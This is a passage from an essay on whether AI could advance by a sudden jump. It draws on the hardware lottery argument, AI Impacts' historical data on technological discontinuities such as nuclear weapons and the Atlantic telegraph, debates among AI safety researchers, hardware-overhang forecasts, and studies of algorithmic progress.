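AI researchers also rely on equipment developed for other purposes. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they run well on the available chips and software, whatever their other merits. Neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, spend much of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor handles a few instructions at a time and fetches data through a narrow channel. A graphics processor, or GPU, carries out thousands of simple operations at once, because video games must colour every dot on the screen many times a second.

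Engineers designed special chips for neural networks around 1990, but Hooker explains that these had too few buyers to cover the cost of improving them. Gamers provided that market for GPUs, which researchers began using to train neural networks in the 2000s. Software also mattered, because until the mid-1990s most AI researchers worked in Lisp or Prolog, which suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

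The same advantage now helps some neural networks more than others. The *Transformer*, the design behind today's language models, relates every piece of a text to the others through large multiplications that suit GPUs well. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a type of graph neural network, a network that passes information along links between items, in which every item is linked to every other. Networks that follow only selected links have fewer connections to process, but they are orders of magnitude slower to train on current chips because GPUs handle irregular patterns of links badly. Hooker gives another example, the *capsule network*, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips.

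Chipmakers then adapt their products to the winning design, much as each purchase adds value in Arthur's model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 added a unit called the Transformer Engine, and that the next generation moved data to and from memory more than twice as fast. It attributes the continued dominance of GPUs as much to their software and tools as to the chips, since GPUs keep their lead even over rivals with equal or better specifications.

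None of this shows that a better design lost, as *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out while arguing that available hardware determined which ideas became practical enough to dominate. Hooker likewise acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. The word "lottery" also exaggerates the role of chance. The Transformer's designers wanted a network that could process a whole text in parallel, so its good fit with GPUs was partly deliberate.

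*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialised chips could lock in Transformers and hold back *text diffusion*, which writes by repeatedly refining a whole passage instead of adding one word at a time. This may be a weak example, because a different way of writing text does not necessarily need a different chip. Text-diffusion models can themselves use Transformers, and in 2025 Inception Labs released a commercial text-diffusion model that ran very fast on ordinary Nvidia GPUs.

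*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) proposes deliberately matching algorithms and chips by designing them together. Physics-based ASICs, which are chips made for one kind of task, would use the physical behaviour of their circuits directly instead of making the circuits imitate an idealised general-purpose computer. They might make much better use of existing chip factories, but the algorithms would have to change too.

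### Surprise and delay on a neglected route

Lock-in can hide a good route because nobody develops it far enough to see how good it is. In the example where B improved faster than A, B would have been worth 305 after 100 purchases, but buyers only ever saw it when it was worth 5. Arthur expected history to contain a "fossil record" of abandoned technologies that might have done as well as the winners with equal development. One candidate is the steam car. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam car engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. However, the steam engine was a design on paper, while petrol engines had 70 years of road experience by then.

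A crowded research field can leave such a route almost unexplored. Suppose each team that looks in the right area has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it each year. If 1,000 teams look there, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is about 63%. If 990 of them work on designs that suit the dominant hardware and only ten look in the right area, the chance falls to about 1%. An outsider who counted 1,000 teams would greatly overestimate how thoroughly they had searched that area.

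But a neglected route also lacks its own tools and suppliers. According to Hooker, developing a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and chips based on new materials can take 10 to 20 years. Chip companies are reluctant to pay for a new chip unless they expect its use to last more than three years. Meanwhile, the established technology keeps improving, and everyone else can see the new one coming from the orders for factories and equipment.

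Electric cars had to wait much longer for suitable batteries. Petrol cars had displaced them by the 1920s. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for portable electronics in 1991, and in 2008 Tesla's first car used nearly 7,000 small cells of the kind found in laptops. The idea of an electric car was more than a century old by then. Makers of cameras and computers had largely paid for the batteries' development, as gamers had for the graphics chips used to run neural networks.

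A sudden jump is therefore most plausible when a neglected approach can use technology already developed for the dominant one. In AI, that means a new algorithm that runs on existing GPUs. Byrnes expects a sudden jump from a small team, which depends on the algorithm not needing new hardware. A team that first had to develop a new chip would need far more money and several years.

Ideas that run well on GPUs are also the easiest to test, so the ideas researchers have neglected are more likely to run badly on GPUs. Such an idea could still cause a surprise. An algorithm that used GPUs at only 1% of their normal efficiency but needed a thousandth as much computation would finish the job in a tenth of the GPU time. For a neglected algorithm to cause a surprise, its savings in computation would have to outweigh its lower efficiency, and its results in small trials would have to be poor enough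 to make most researchers give up on it.

### Whether AGI could be on another branch

In a 2021 online discussion, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, asked why people dismissed this possibility. He imagined a niche area of machine learning producing AGI in 2026 and revealing that GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, had been in a very different part of the tech tree. Researchers can't know facts that nobody has discovered yet, however good their field is at finding profitable ideas.

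Bensinger compared this to an alien in 1800 announcing that new physics would one day allow a bomb that could destroy a city. Listeners could not have known whether building it would take a nation or one determined scientist. Because of the physics involved, the bomb turned out to need rare materials and an enormous industrial project. If it had needed only a clever argument, someone might have worked it out alone, as Andrew Wiles did with Fermat's Last Theorem over seven years of secret work. Bensinger did not expect AGI to be as extreme a case as Wiles's proof, and said that a detailed understanding of how to reach AGI from current systems would be a good reason to reject the scenario.

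Earlier in the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave reasons to doubt such surprises. Valuable technologies generally take a lot of work, and larger rewards attract more people to do it. The Wright brothers could know something others didn't because aviation was a tiny field with little money in it. In an industry as large as machine learning or chipmaking, Christiano thinks people are unlikely to have missed a small idea with a huge effect. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later replied to Bensinger that many start-ups also have plausible stories about revolutionising their industries. Anyone who puts the chance of a surprise in AI above 5% because nobody can rule it out needs a reason not to believe the start-ups too.

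Christiano's argument is strongest for ideas that researchers can test with few resources on equipment they already have. It is weaker if most researchers explore the same approaches, as Hooker suggests. Language models were still the dominant route in 2026, which fits Christiano's view, but this would also be true if the field were locked in and nobody had yet found the other route.

A reader of the discussion suggested that the field was also unevenly explored. In 2021, methods for predicting text were already mature, but *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error, was much less developed, so the reader thought a small group could still make a large advance in it. Reinforcement learning brought large gains in reasoning from 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model. But those gains came from applying it to existing language models on existing chips, and large companies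 led the work.

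## How often technology has jumped, and why

Whether 5% is a fair starting estimate for a surprise in AI depends on how often other technologies have jumped. The largest count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and three colleagues expanded until 2020. They collected historical data on measures such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, and looked for events that put a measure far ahead of its earlier trend.

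### Counting jumps in years

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year. If a new machine now raises it to 800, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that rate. Where a measure had grown by a steady percentage, the researchers projected that percentage forward instead.

The study recorded every jump of at least ten years, and called a jump *robust* if the researchers judged the old trend regular enough that the new figure clearly did not belong to it. Across 38 trends, it found 88 jumps, which came from 63 events. Only ten events caused a robust jump of more than a century. Twelve of the trends (32%) contained at least one such jump.

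Counting in years can make a modest advance look enormous. The Eiffel Tower was about twice as tall as the Great Pyramid, but it counts as a jump of roughly 10,000 years because the height record had barely moved for four thousand years. (It is not among the ten robust cases.) The result also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady trend in ship size. But warships had been increasing in size at an accelerating rate, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that continues this acceleration.

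The 32% is too high for technology in general, because the researchers mostly picked trends that seemed likely to contain a sudden leap and offered bounties for suggestions. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper limit. Even so, many famous candidates turned out to be gradual. Penicillin caused no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis, which fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used the drug widely. The two AI measures, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in an image-recognition contest, had no ten-year jump either, although the contest had only two years of earlier results. Grace (2020) nevertheless concludes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps are more common than she had thought, partly because the team found many where it wasn't particularly looking.

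Grace estimates that an average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump, or about 5% over half a century. But such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend, because each one is so large. The annual rate is useful for estimating whether AI will jump in a given year, but an estimate of whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human ability, during a jump should start nearer 14%. Both figures are probably too high, because they come from trends that looked sudden to begin with.

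Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, contributed a rougher count to the 2021 discussion between Bensinger, Christiano and others. Sempere went through the histories of 50 technologies, from condoms to radar, and guessed whether each contained a jump and how big it was. The guess was yes for 19, maybe for 13, and no or probably not for 18. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had a plausible jump that Sempere called big.

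This sample is less biased than AI Impacts', but its verdicts are not based on measurements. Sempere explained Gutenberg's printing press as an overhang from Chinese printing, then marked the explanation as probably wrong after a reader pointed out that European printers had almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that transistors were a jump, because the type used in today's chips was at first slower and less reliable than its rival.

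Shah accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but went far below 5% for the specific question about AI. One reason to go lower is that a forecast about AGI concerns a single moment, while a jump could come at any point in the field's history. If a field passes ten milestones and a jump is equally likely at each, a 24% chance over the whole history means a 2.4% chance at any one milestone. Jumps may not be equally likely at every milestone, though, and much of the disagreement is over whether AGI is an unusual one.

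### What caused the ten largest jumps

Grace describes each of the ten events and suggests causes for most. The table sorts the events by the cause that seems most important.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 | Spending |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 | Spending |
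| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Threshold |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Threshold |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude | 227 | Spending |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of an Atlantic crossing | 351 | Threshold |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 | Spending and a new idea |
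| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 | Sudden prerequisite |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | Threshold |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | Late idea |

The four threshold cases all involve crossing the Atlantic, where a machine that gets most of the way is useless. The Wright brothers' Flyer had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. If it had had the range to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in liner speeds. Aeroplanes could not fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record for crossing speed jumped that day because it reflected, for the first time, sixteen years of ordinary progress in aeroplane speed.

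The missile is an even clearer case because it coasts without power for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to make the crossing. An airliner had crossed at 288 knots in 1945. The first missile with enough range was therefore certain to break the record by a huge margin, and Grace points out that anyone comparing the speeds of rockets and aircraft could have predicted this.

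Telegraphs already worked on land when the first Atlantic cable opened in 1858. The cable carried 98 words in 16 hours, while a ship took about nine days, so it was faster only for messages shorter than about 1,400 words. It soon failed, and its promoter, Cyrus Field, needed years to raise the money for another. The replacement brought a second jump, which was large because the ocean is wide, and the lack of money explains much of its timing.

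In the spending cases, people could probably have built something much larger before anyone chose to pay for it. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds, and it lost money for years. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and gave up accuracy and payload for range.

The gun's jump may also be smaller than it looks. Grace gives the earlier altitude record as about a mile, but Tsiolkovskiy wrote in 1903 that unmanned balloons had reached 22 km. AI Impacts' data include a balloon at about 7 km in 1803. If the record rose from 7 to 22 km over that century, the gun's 42 km was roughly 40 years ahead of the trend assuming constant percentage growth, or 120 years ahead assuming linear growth.

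The George Washington Bridge's span was nearly twice as long as the previous record. Its designer, Othmar Ammann, relied on a theory that a long deck needs less stiffening because its own weight resists movement. The bridge also joined New York to New Jersey, a crossing worth an unusual amount of money.

High-temperature superconductors are the best example of a late idea. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature on record had risen by about 0.4 degrees a year, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 two researchers tried ceramics containing oxygen, rather than metal alloys, and found one that worked at around that limit. The following year, a related compound worked at over 90 kelvin. Chemists make it by mixing and baking powders, so they could probably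 have produced it decades earlier if anyone had thought to look.

This is the only one of the ten that is clearly a late idea, but the method would miss many others because AI Impacts sets aside measures that start from zero, such as the number of scooters of a new brand. Ether anaesthesia was probably possible for decades before anyone used it in surgery, but there was no earlier trend in painless operations for it to break. AI Impacts argues that an important invention should still cause a jump in some broader measure, but admits that it may not have looked at broad enough ones.

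### Explosives became stronger but not cheaper

By 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as strong as TNT, weight for weight. The best explosive was 4,500 times as strong as TNT by 1945 and 5 million times as strong by 1960, according to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). Since early gunpowder, explosives had doubled in strength about once every 600 years. The first nuclear weapons added about 11 doublings at once, which AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates to 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

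In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) attributes the jump in explosive power partly to the gap in energy per kilogram between chemical and nuclear sources. A kilogram of TNT releases 4.6 megajoules, and a kilogram of uranium can release about 80 million. Even the best chemical fuel in her comparison holds thousands of times less energy per kilogram than the weakest nuclear source. Still, an inefficient first bomb could have been only slightly more powerful than chemical explosives, just as the first record-breaking jet cars were only slightly faster than cars with piston engines. Grace suggests that feeble nuclear bombs were impossible because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, called a *critical mass*.

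The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that weak nuclear bombs are possible. The United States later built one, the Davy Crockett, with the force of only about 10 tons of TNT, but its warhead weighed about 23 kg, so it was still around 400 times as strong as the same weight of TNT. Gwern's better example is a bomb made from low-grade plutonium, which can blow itself apart before it releases much energy. In any case, critical mass explains little of the jump. The first bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and Grace calculates that even steady improvement over those years would have meant about 1,000 years of progress every year.

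The price per unit of energy did not fall so suddenly. AI Impacts compares, in 2014 dollars, what it costs to get as much energy as a ton of TNT releases from different sources.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
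| Nuclear weapons in a US plan of 2013 | $400 |

These figures are rough, and the first two cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb. Energy is also a poor guide to destruction. The area a blast damages grows with roughly the two-thirds power of its energy, so 20,000 one-ton bombs, well spread out, would damage about 27 times as much ground as one 20,000-ton bomb. But Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, notes that one plane can deliver a nuclear bomb, while many small bombs need many planes and crews, which cost much more than the explosives. So it is unclear whether destruction per dollar jumped in 1945.

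As in the gun-makers example, people who see a valuable threshold ahead may spend until most of the gain per dollar disappears. Grace describes a second way investment can smooth progress, even without a threshold. Suppose every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, and people start each one as soon as it is worth the money. A project that is a great bargain this year was already a good one last year, so somebody would have done it then. New technologies could still be spectacular, but only if they were also very expensive.

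Grace points out that the history of the atomic bomb does not fit this explanation, although the bomb seems to. Nobody in 1935 had considered building a bomb and decided to wait until it was cheaper. Most physicists did not think one was plausible until about 1939, and within a few years the American government was spending a noticeable share of national income on it.

Another of Grace's explanations is that the United States paid extra for speed. It pursued several methods of enriching uranium at once, which took about half of the project's budget. A country at war may spend so much to get a weapon sooner that the weapon is hardly better value than the old ones. The cost later fell to about a fortieth of the early figure, which is consistent with this explanation, although larger bombs and decades of practice would also have lowered it.

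The wider data give some support to the idea that investment smooths progress in what people pay for. Measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The three measures closest to overall value for money had none, but they were also the hardest to estimate. Even if the idea is right, it is limited comfort when the danger depends on a measure that does jump. In August 1945, for example, the atomic bomb allowed one aircraft to destroy a city, regardless of what the bomb had cost.

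### Poor first versions, and the bomb as an exception

The examples of the slow steamship and the failing telegraph cable come from Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), which also describes other poor first versions. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin produced too little of it to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

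Progress then tends to speed up. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in under 40. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years before 1945, but every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented. Computer hardware, however, improved at a remarkably steady pace through several changes of technology. Grace's data fit the general pattern. Of the 38 trends, 15 changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

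Korzekwa also finds that major advances tend to follow a period of accelerating progress, though he admits that almost everything was accelerating between 1700 and 1950. Experts often disagree until the last moment about what will work. The team behind the first Atlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel through very long cables, which eventually led to the cable's failure. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected the first atomic bomb not to work at all.

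Korzekwa thought that wartime haste, secrecy and scarcity explain why the first nuclear weapon was not a poor first version. A reader disagreed, arguing that the physics made the bomb powerful whatever the circumstances. The Hiroshima bomb was crude, with hardly any moving parts, but it was still far more powerful than any conventional bomb.

Korzekwa replied with the laser as a counterexample. Its physical advantage over other lamps was at least as great as the atomic bomb's over other explosives, and the first useful laser was about as simple as the Hiroshima bomb, but the very first laser was not very useful. Anyone could afford to build a bad laser and then improve it, whereas the Hiroshima bomb used roughly a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so nobody would have built a bad one for practice. Both explanations can be true, since physics made any efficient bomb powerful, and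 the cost of the material encouraged the designers to make the first one small enough for an aircraft to carry.

The exception also depends on which version counts as the first. If Fermi's half-watt pile was the first step in nuclear energy, it is an excellent example of a useless first version. Another objection was that anyone free to choose the starting point, measure and period can make almost any invention fit. The patterns are too loose to predict much about a particular case, but the reason for the exception may apply to AI. Korzekwa expects early versions of new AI methods to be poor, but thinks a multi-billion-dollar government effort might produce one that is dangerous from the start.

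### What someone in 1800 should expect of a "superbomb"

Bensinger also used the alien's message of 1800 to ask how far history can guide a forecast. In this example, the listeners believe that new physics will allow a bomb able to destroy at least a city. Bensinger thought they could not confidently call it very unlikely that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth. The power of a new kind of bomb depends on how it works, and the listeners could learn almost nothing about that from records of the sizes of ships and buildings.

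Shah thought the listeners should start from past technologies and then adjust. If one technology in 20 had caused a comparable break with the past, they should start with a probability of about 5% that AI would too. Shah compared this to hearing that a stranger, Alice, has a fake skeleton hidden in her house. We can reasonably doubt the claim at first, then change our minds when we learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah agreed that "totally new physics" should change the estimate in a similar way, but saw nothing like it in AI.

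Bensinger answered that human intelligence is such a detail, because it let one species do chemistry and particle physics, which it had not evolved to do. Bensinger thought that someone who knows AGI would resemble a new kind of human should stop consulting the history of technologies like steam engines and telescopes, just as someone already standing in a bookshop can ignore the fact that most shops don't sell books. Shah saw no reason to think that the brain was a different kind of thing from the neural networks that already existed.

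Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested that history could still be useful because it shows that great leaps of insight are rare and that people overestimate how different new technologies are. Bensinger did not think either fact would help anyone estimate the force of a nuclear explosion.

One reader thought that people in 1800 had good evidence that a nuclear bomb would not destroy the planet. Meteors strike and volcanoes erupt without setting off a runaway reaction, so starting one would take very unusual conditions. Another reader replied that a nuclear bomb creates such conditions. Physicists on the Manhattan Project later took the danger seriously enough to calculate whether the atmosphere could ignite, and concluded that it would not. This supports Bensinger's view that the answer had to come from physics, but nobody in 1800 could have done the calculation.

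Bensinger and Shah mainly disagree about whether AGI involves anything comparable to new physics. The superbomb story can't settle this, because the alien announces the new physics at the start. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI will rest on something as new as fission was, and that a jump is 50% likely if it does and 3% likely if it doesn't. The overall chance of a jump is then about 12%. Doubling the 3% raises the total to about 15%, while doubling the 20% raises it to about 22%. A better count of past jumps would therefore help less than better evidence about how intelligence works.

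### Gradual causes and sudden effects

Earlier in the same series of discussions, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether gradual progress in AI would have gradual effects. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was responding to an essay in which Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. On this view, AI will visibly transform the economy before it becomes powerful enough to do anything more drastic, but Yudkowsky expected no such warning.

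Christiano argues that developers will make each system as useful as they can, so a slightly weaker but still valuable version will come before any extremely powerful one. He expects large jumps mainly where people have spent little. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, improved on earlier programs faster than the trend because a large laboratory had taken up a problem that individual programmers used to work on, but Christiano put the jump at only a few years of progress. He expects investment in AI to become so large that nobody will be able to cause a jump this way again.

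Yudkowsky replies that having 95% of a technology may not give even 10% of its effect. Chimpanzees have nearly all the machinery of the human brain, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also says that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. On chimpanzees, Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, whereas AI companies will be trying to make their systems useful. This is a fair reason not to expect AI to repeat human evolution, but it doesn't show that useful intermediate designs exist.

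Events since 2021 have not settled the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expected coding assistants to improve gradually from OpenAI's first Codex, which he didn't yet consider useful, and they have become far more capable over many releases. But Yudkowsky also thought coding assistants could get much better before any sudden change, so Christiano's successful prediction is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

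Yudkowsky's other main example is the nuclear pile, in which a chain reaction dies out if the multiplication factor is 0.999 but grows if it is 1.001. He is right that the output changes abruptly, but the factor rose gradually, and Fermi's colleagues measured it as they tried purer materials. Watching only for heat would have given them no warning, but these measurements let them predict that a large enough pile would work, and they had control strips ready when it did.

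An early warning for AI would need a similar measure of how close a system is to a threshold, and researchers have not agreed on one. When Christiano proposed measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, Yudkowsky said it would be "a cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

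## Whether AI was waiting for ideas or for computers

A sudden jump in AI is most plausible if spare computing power is already available when someone finds a missing idea. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a forecast in which the idea hardly matters. In that forecast, computers more powerful than a human brain become cheap within a few decades, software for human-level AI probably follows within another two decades, and human-level AI probably exists before 2060. Critics usually dispute the step from hardware to software, because people can own a powerful computer without knowing how to make it think.

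### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

If hardware is the limit, developers already have a workable method, and they build a human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer big enough to run it. Running it takes nearly all their compute, so they can't run many more copies until they get more hardware.

If software is the limit, computers keep improving while researchers look for the method, which creates a hardware overhang. If compute per dollar grows by 40% a year and the method comes 20 years late, a budget that could have run one copy of the AI at the start of the delay can run about 840 copies at the end of it, or one much faster copy. People who think the software is easy should therefore expect AI to arrive early and gradually, and people who think it is hard should expect it late and suddenly. Sandberg found it hard to see a coherent case for a late but smooth arrival.

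Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* gives a reason to suspect that software was holding AI back. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without a comparably large improvement in machine intelligence.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, one of the forecasters Shulman and Sandberg had in mind, had already argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that progress was slow because AI researchers had not received the extra computing power. From 1960 to 1990 they used the gains to buy cheaper machines, and a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second, roughly enough to match an insect.

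Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement in about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach this level in the 2020s.

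Moravec's hardware forecast was good. By 2022 a graphics card costing under $2,000 could do about 80 trillion calculations a second. But his estimate covered only the computing power needed to run a mind, and today's AI also has to be trained. By rough public estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which would take that card nearly 8,000 years.

This difference also weakens the claim that hardware-limited AI would arrive without spare capacity. Language models process and generate text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model on one token takes about as much computation as generating three tokens with it. Developers who spend 100 days training a model on 10 trillion tokens could therefore use the same chips to generate 30 trillion in the next 100 days. That is equivalent to about 350,000 copies running at once, each generating ten tokens a second.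 The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but it would still be large.

AI Impacts does not think this implies a jump, because the new copies would mostly replace something slightly worse, as in its audio player example. This is a good answer as long as the previous system was only slightly worse.

AI may have been waiting for an idea rather than for computers if intelligence depends on a single simple discovery, which AI Impacts calls the "one algorithm" argument. If researchers can reach intelligence in one or a few steps, each step should bring an enormous gain. Evolution found human intelligence relatively quickly, which suggests that it may be simple. Some people also suspect that the kinds of thinking needed to play Go would cover a large class of intellectual work, given a way to get oriented in each new subject. Others think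 that *deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers, is already the one algorithm and needs only more hardware and some adjustment.

Finding a missing algorithm could cause a jump, while adding hardware to a known one would normally bring steady progress. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and that jumps are still rare, so anyone predicting a jump from a simple algorithm needs a reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions. They also need evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. High-temperature superconductors are one example, but a single case doesn't establish a tendency. The history of neural networks is a more direct test because it shows which missing input had held up each advance.

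### From reading digits to writing text

A neural network's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. *Backpropagation* calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error, so that the computer can change them all in the right direction. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying mathematics in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that a network trained this way could learn useful features by itself. Computers of the 1970s could have trained very small networks with backpropagation, so the idea probably came later than the computers it needed. But it had no dramatic effect when it arrived, because small networks could do so little.

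In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from US ZIP codes. The table shows roughly how much computation it took to train this network and some later systems.

| System | Calculations in training | Main ideas |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | Backpropagation; filters that scan an image |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | The same, with changes that made large networks easier to train |
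| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | The Transformer, from 2017 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | The Transformer; training on human feedback, from 2017 |

AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the object in a photograph. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet was recognisably a descendant of the digit reader, but LeCun's workstation would have needed about 60,000 years to train it. The team trained it in under a week on two graphics cards, which had become reasonably easy to program for purposes other than graphics in 2007. Training also required 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, which only appeared in 2009. If the photographs were the last prerequisite, AlexNet came about three years after it became possible.

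For language, researchers did lack an important idea until the Transformer appeared in 2017. Before then, the leading networks processed text one word at a time, which suited graphics chips badly. Much of the progress that followed came from spending more. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI's researchers also had new evidence that performance would keep improving predictably as models grew, which made it easier to justify spending much more.

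Other methods did not work until models were large enough. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, so a model that never gets one learns nothing. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it began to work on language models partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Anyone who proposed it in 2019 would have had the idea before its prerequisite existed, as Tsiolkovskiy did.

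### Modern methods on the data of 1989

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the 1989 digit reader to test how much LeCun's team could have gained from later ideas alone (*Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*). The original data had disappeared, so he shrank images from a later collection to the same 16 by 16 pixels and used the same number of them, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. LeCun's network had taken three days to train and misread 5% of the test digits. Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 4.09%.

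Karpathy then added methods that researchers had developed or adopted since 1989, including a better way of scoring errors, a better rule for adjusting the parameters, small shifts of the training images to add variety, and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. These changes cut the error rate by about 60%, to 1.59%, without making the network slower to use.

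Further progress depended on data and computation as well as methods. Training on about seven times as many images reduced the error rate again, to 1.25%. Karpathy expected a larger network to help too, but it would have required more computation.

So a lack of ideas did limit performance on this small task in 1989. The improved network needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23, so LeCun's workstation could have trained it in roughly ten days. But the benefit was fewer misread digits, and no methods would have let the same machine recognise photographs or write an essay. Finding the methods also takes computing power. Karpathy could test a change in about five minutes, while a researcher in 1989 would have waited days for each result. Cheaper computers probably helped researchers find some of the ideas sooner.

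*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, describes a similar comparison from another field, programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Over about 20 years, new programs on old computers solved about as many problems as old programs on new computers. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes an earlier review by Grace of chess, Go, physics simulations and other tasks, in which better methods contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Grace considered those figures optimistic, since people tend to measure problems they are making progress on.

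### Improvements that need a large computer

These comparisons assume that a better method gives the same benefit on any computer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the old method uses an amount of compute *C*, the new one can match it with *C*/*f*(*C*), where *f*(*C*) measures the improvement. A *scale-invariant* improvement has the same *f* at every size, so it might halve the compute needed for both a small model and a huge one. A *scale-dependent* improvement saves a larger factor as the models get bigger.

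The difference comes from how models learn. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. Some loss is unavoidable, and as compute increases, the rest shrinks roughly as 1/*C*^*b* for the old method and 1/*C*^*a* for the new one. If *a* is larger than *b*, the saving grows in proportion to

*C*^(1 − *b*/*a*)

Suppose *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.07, which are invented but realistic values. Every tenfold increase in compute then doubles the saving. A method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 8 in a run of 10¹⁶ calculations cuts it by a factor of about 500 at 10²² and saves nothing at 10¹³.

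Such small exponents also help explain Sandberg's puzzle. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their own Transformer, which means that a billionfold increase in compute reduces the avoidable loss only about sevenfold. Slow progress on fast-growing hardware therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an idea is missing.

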